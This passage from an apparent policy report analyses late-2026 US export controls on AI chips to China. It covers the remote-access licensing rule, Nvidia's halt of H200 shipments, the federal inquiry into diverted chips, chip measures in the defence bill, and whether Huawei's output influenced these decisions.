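The most important machines are harder to restrict because they come from allied countries. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the best lithography equipment, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to enforce restrictions that hurt their own companies, or Washington would have to impose its rules on them. Chinese factories would also keep the machines they have already bought, although the machines need parts and repairs.

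A more basic objection to giving up controls on finished chips is that Beijing might still want the best ones. It has refused the H20 and most H200s, but Washington hasn't offered it Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and nobody knows whether it would refuse those. When Beijing did admit some H200s, it asked buyers to show that no Chinese chip would meet their needs. If Washington dropped its controls because Beijing turns American chips away, Beijing could start importing the chips that Huawei can't match. The controls on the best chips therefore still matter, even if those on the H200 have lost much of their effect.

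Memory has received the least attention in the recent changes. Smugglers still bring HBM into China despite the 2024 ban, but the new remote-access control doesn't apply to it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The tracking proposed in the defence bill is for AI chips. If Epoch AI is right that memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, this is a serious omission.

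### The remote-access rule

Until November, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips abroad without a licence. For example, a company in Beijing that could not import an H100 could use one in Malaysia. This was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued an opinion in 2009 that export rules did not cover the supply of computing power over the internet. The bureau confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

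The new rule deals with this by controlling the chips in the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips when three conditions hold:

- The sender knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will give customers direct or indirect access to computing power.
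- Those customers include companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
- The data centre will supply those companies with a "significant volume" of computing power.

The rule covers a Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the location of the parent counts. If a data centre finds Chinese customers after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs the licence.

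Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million points of total processing performance. This is the same score that the government uses to decide which chips need a licence. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, so the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips, so they easily exceed the rule's limit. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because it applies to the combined total across data centres that are networked to work as one.

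The rule has some large exceptions. It doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok. But the same chips can also train language models, so enforcement will depend on how closely data centres watch their customers. The rule also seems to leave out chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, because its text refers to exports and overseas data centres.

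Officials will review applications case by case. This standard is looser than the presumption of denial in the 2022 rule for finished chips, and it lets the administration approve some rentals if it wants to bargain with Beijing.

Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those without one must then stop the service or "face future export restrictions". The US government can't easily take back chips that are already in Malaysia or Thailand, but it can stop the owner from buying more, which would hurt companies that expect to keep expanding the most.

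The bureau also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will divert chips. The requirement applies even if a data centre has no Chinese customers. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones.

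The rule also requires factories that make or package advanced processors to presume that such a processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The bureau has reduced the ways to show this for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. This part of the rule is the most closely connected to Huawei's own production, since Huawei reportedly got wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024.

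The rule may still change, as companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects argument over how to add up separate sites when applying the threshold. The firm also says some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable.

It is unclear who was in charge of the policy. Around 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finishing the rule, which could help it answer its critics. Three days later, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas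 data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen another agency write one of the bureau's rules. The announcement suggests that officials outside the Commerce Department had taken over at least part of its China policy.

### Nvidia's halt of sales to China

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters.

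*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the chips matters more than the forecast, because the company had left these sales out of its August forecast too and then sold $2.4 billion of the chips.

The most likely commercial reason for the halt is that Beijing was not letting the chips in. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, so there was little point in adding more. The remote-access rule doesn't explain the halt, because it did not withdraw permission to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

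Politics may also have mattered. Huang had resigned five days before Kress's announcement, in a scandal that had drawn attention to chips reaching China. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). After the scandal, Nvidia had good reason to give up a business that brought in about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Both explanations fit the timing, and Nvidia may have had both in mind.

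The halt's effect on China depends on whether Chinese companies were using the chips or storing them. The $2.4 billion of sales in the October quarter would be about 96,000 H200s, which have roughly the computing power of the same number of H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output averages 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in 2026. If Chinese companies were using all of those H200s, they would lose more than two fifths as much computing power as Huawei supplies. If they were only storing them, the halt would have almost no effect for now.

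For now, the halt also rules out the remedy that Huang and David Sacks proposed for Huawei's growth, because Nvidia can't take customers from Huawei without shipping chips.

Nvidia went further later in November, when it told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). Dell and Supermicro, which build the servers, told buyers there that Nvidia would block their orders. All four countries are on the government's new list, but the rule allows licensed sales and exempts American-owned companies. If Nvidia stopped every order, it did more than the rule required.

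This could limit Chinese companies' access to new chips sooner than the rule itself. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February to get a licence, but they can't expand in the meantime if no servers arrive. It was unclear how long the halt would last.

On 30 November Nvidia also announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits, according to Faisal. The software may help find missing chips, but if a chip is where it should be, the software won't identify a Chinese customer who uses that chip over the internet.

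### The inquiry into diverted chips

*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported on 29 November that federal investigators were examining whether anyone had unlawfully rerouted Nvidia chips to China, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies. Much of the attention has been on Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. Huang testified on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting them, and that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with the government.

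Huang accepted at the hearing that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) treated this as an admission that he now believed it. He still had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers were not responsible, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Both statements can be true because Nvidia sells chips to companies that build computers, and a computer may change hands several times before it reaches China.

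The scale of the diversion is unknown. The Information has alleged that Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At $25,000 each, that would be about 280,000 chips. Matching the computing power Huawei supplied in China in the first half of 2026 would have taken about 200,000 smuggled H200s on top of Nvidia's licensed sales. The alleged sales might overturn Huawei's lead for those six months if most of the chips arrived in 2026, but probably would not if the sales stretched over several years.

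It is also unclear how far the federal inquiry has progressed. Huang told Warren that he did not recall anyone in the government questioning him about smuggling. Warren contrasted the inquiry with Trump's statement that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. During the hearing, Trump wrote that if investigators found nothing important, Huang should be free to continue his work.

The White House had also helped Huang return as chief executive in late November. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported his testimony that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job. Vice President JD Vance had offered to let Nvidia's board speak to officials who could reassure it about his return. This gives Congress a reason to conduct its own investigation, although it does not show that the White House interfered with the earlier one.

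Members of two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel the next day. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he fails to appear at a hearing on 17 December, though he has said he will attend. His testimony could matter more for the controls than Huang's because his department decides which chip sales to approve.

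### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep a chip measure called the GAIN AI Act out of the bill. This year three measures have got further. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on 17 July that Congress was moving to include them. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill.

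Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the three measures needed, and he gave it on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang. As Faisal describes them, they would do the following:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
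- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Nvidia already can't legally sell Blackwell chips in China, so the ban would mainly stop the president from offering them to Beijing in a trade deal for a year and a half. The H200 would remain legal to sell with a licence, but Congress could try to stop individual sales.

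The MATCH Act could do more to slow Huawei, since SMIC and China's memory makers depend on foreign machines, but negotiators have weakened it. An earlier draft banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one lets them do so with American permission. How much the Act hurts Chinese factories will depend on how often officials grant that permission.

The bill also has language on remote access, backed by the Republican senator Dave McCormick. This language would overlap with the November rule, but a law is harder to undo than a rule. The Trump administration dropped the January 2025 rule on its own authority four months after its predecessor issued it, and a later administration could drop the November rule the same way.

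None of this was law by early December. Congressional leaders still had to publish the final text, both chambers had to vote on it, and Trump had to sign it. A chip measure can be dropped late in the process, as the GAIN AI Act was. But Nvidia was in a much weaker position to lobby than a year earlier.

### Whether Huawei's lead caused any of this

The officials who explained these decisions did not cite Huawei's lead. The bureau's announcement of the remote-access rule does not mention the company, and the rule's summary gives other reasons, chiefly that Chinese companies could use rented American chips to train advanced models. Scott did not mention Huawei in his opening statement on 3 December, and neither did Huang in his written testimony.

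The timing also suggests that all of these proposals would have existed without the autumn reports of Huawei's lead. The three measures were already on their way into the defence bill two months before Xu made his claim and three months before IDC's figures appeared. Officials had been considering remote access since at least October 2023, when the bureau asked for comments on cloud services.

The scandal at Nvidia better explains why so much happened in November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal, and Morrison Foerster also linked the rule's release to worldwide attention on diverted chips. But officials probably had most of the rule ready already, and the scandal made it urgent to publish. They could hardly have written such a detailed rule in the three days after Huang resigned.

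They also had an earlier reason to act. In July the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, one of the five countries that now need licences. Unlike Huawei's sales in China, this was a direct example of the problem the rule addresses.

Huawei's lead may have influenced people who did not mention it, probably in one of two ways. Those who thought it proved that the controls had failed would likely have wanted to let Nvidia sell more, but the new measures are all restrictions. Those who wanted to slow Huawei might have supported limits on chipmaking equipment, like those in the MATCH Act. Huawei's growth over several years may well have helped win support for those limits, but the reports of September and October came too late to explain why they were in the bill.

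The best argument that Huawei had an influence concerns Nvidia's halt in shipments. Beijing could keep H200s out partly because Huawei offered an alternative, and the unsold chips in Hong Kong gave Nvidia a reason to stop shipping more. If that was why Nvidia stopped, Huawei's growing output contributed to the decision, whether or not Huawei had passed Nvidia in China.
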